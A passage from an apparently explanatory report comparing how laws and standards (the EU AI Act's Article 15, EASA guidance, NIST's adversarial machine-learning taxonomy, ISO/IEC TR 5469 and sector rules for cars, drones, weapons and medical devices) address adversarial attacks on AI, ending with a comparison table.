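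A European standard may fill part of this gap. The draft described in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* repeats the article's list of attacks and is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a protection is adequate. Using the standard would be voluntary, but if the EU adopts it as an official standard under the Act, a company that follows it would be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

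The Act's reach depends on the product:

- Medical devices are high-risk if they contain AI and need an independent assessment, which includes most diagnostic software. Article 15 will then apply in full, alongside the device rules.
- Cars and civil aircraft, including drones, have their own legislation, and Article 15 does not apply to them directly. Instead, the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for those products.
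- Systems used only for military purposes are outside the Act.

Article 108 creates the link for aviation, and EASA responded with NPA 2025-07. EASA's plan for that work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, bases it on the 2024 concept paper. The concept paper's three objectives on attacks are therefore a likely starting point for binding rules, although a drone in the open category would still not need certification.

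The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. They now start on December 2, 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

Even then, a device already on the market will not have to comply unless its design changes significantly. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices into the group that contains cars and aircraft. If lawmakers agree, Article 15 will apply to devices only through future device rules. Supporters argue that manufacturers shouldn't have to satisfy two overlapping laws, which is a fair complaint about paperwork. But the laws overlap little on this subject, because the device regulation,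 unlike Article 15, doesn't name adversarial examples.

### Shared vocabulary without a test

Two cross-sector documents, neither binding, help companies describe these attacks. NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning separates evasion from poisoning, as described earlier, and also sorts attacks by the attacker's aim. An attack on availability disrupts a system's service or performance, while an attack on integrity makes its outputs wrong. The taxonomy further divides evasion attacks into those meant to cause any wrong answer and those meant to cause a particular one. This is close to the difference between degradation and redirection, though it mostly concerns single outputs rather than a goal that an agent pursues over many steps.

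ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, discusses resilience to adversarial and intentionally malicious inputs as one of the properties that affect safety. It also describes using a conventional safety function to supervise AI-controlled equipment, as the shields in an earlier section do. Because it is a technical report, it contains no requirements that a product could pass or fail.

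The table compares these documents with the main ones for cars. "Test" means some form of security or safety testing, and the notes show where it covers attacks on a model.

| Sector and document | Binding? | Adversarial inputs named? | Test required? | Redirection considered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars: UN Regulation 155 | Yes | No, but sensor manipulation is | Yes, of the chosen protections | No |
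| Cars: ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Not in its scope | Yes, of the AI component | No |
| Aviation: EASA concept paper | Guidance | Yes, as evasion | Yes, of security controls | Only under poisoning |
| Aviation: ED-324 / ARP6983 | Voluntary, still a draft | No, security is out of scope | Yes, but not for attacks | No |
| Drones: US Part 108 | Proposed | No | To industry standards | No |
| Weapons: US Directive 3000.09 | On the department | Decoys and spoofing | Yes, against adaptive adversaries | Partly, as unintended engagements |
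| Medicine: US law and FDA guidance | Law yes, guidance no | Yes, in draft guidance | Security tests expected, none specific to evasion | Not separately |
| Medicine: EU device regulation | Yes | No | Yes, general validation | No |
| Cross-sector: EU AI Act, Article 15 | From August 2028 for medical devices | Yes | Yes, but no set adversarial test | Partly, as altered use or outputs |
| Cross-sector: NIST taxonomy | Voluntary | Yes | No | Partly, as targeted evasion |
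| Cross-sector: ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Information only | Yes | No | Not separately |
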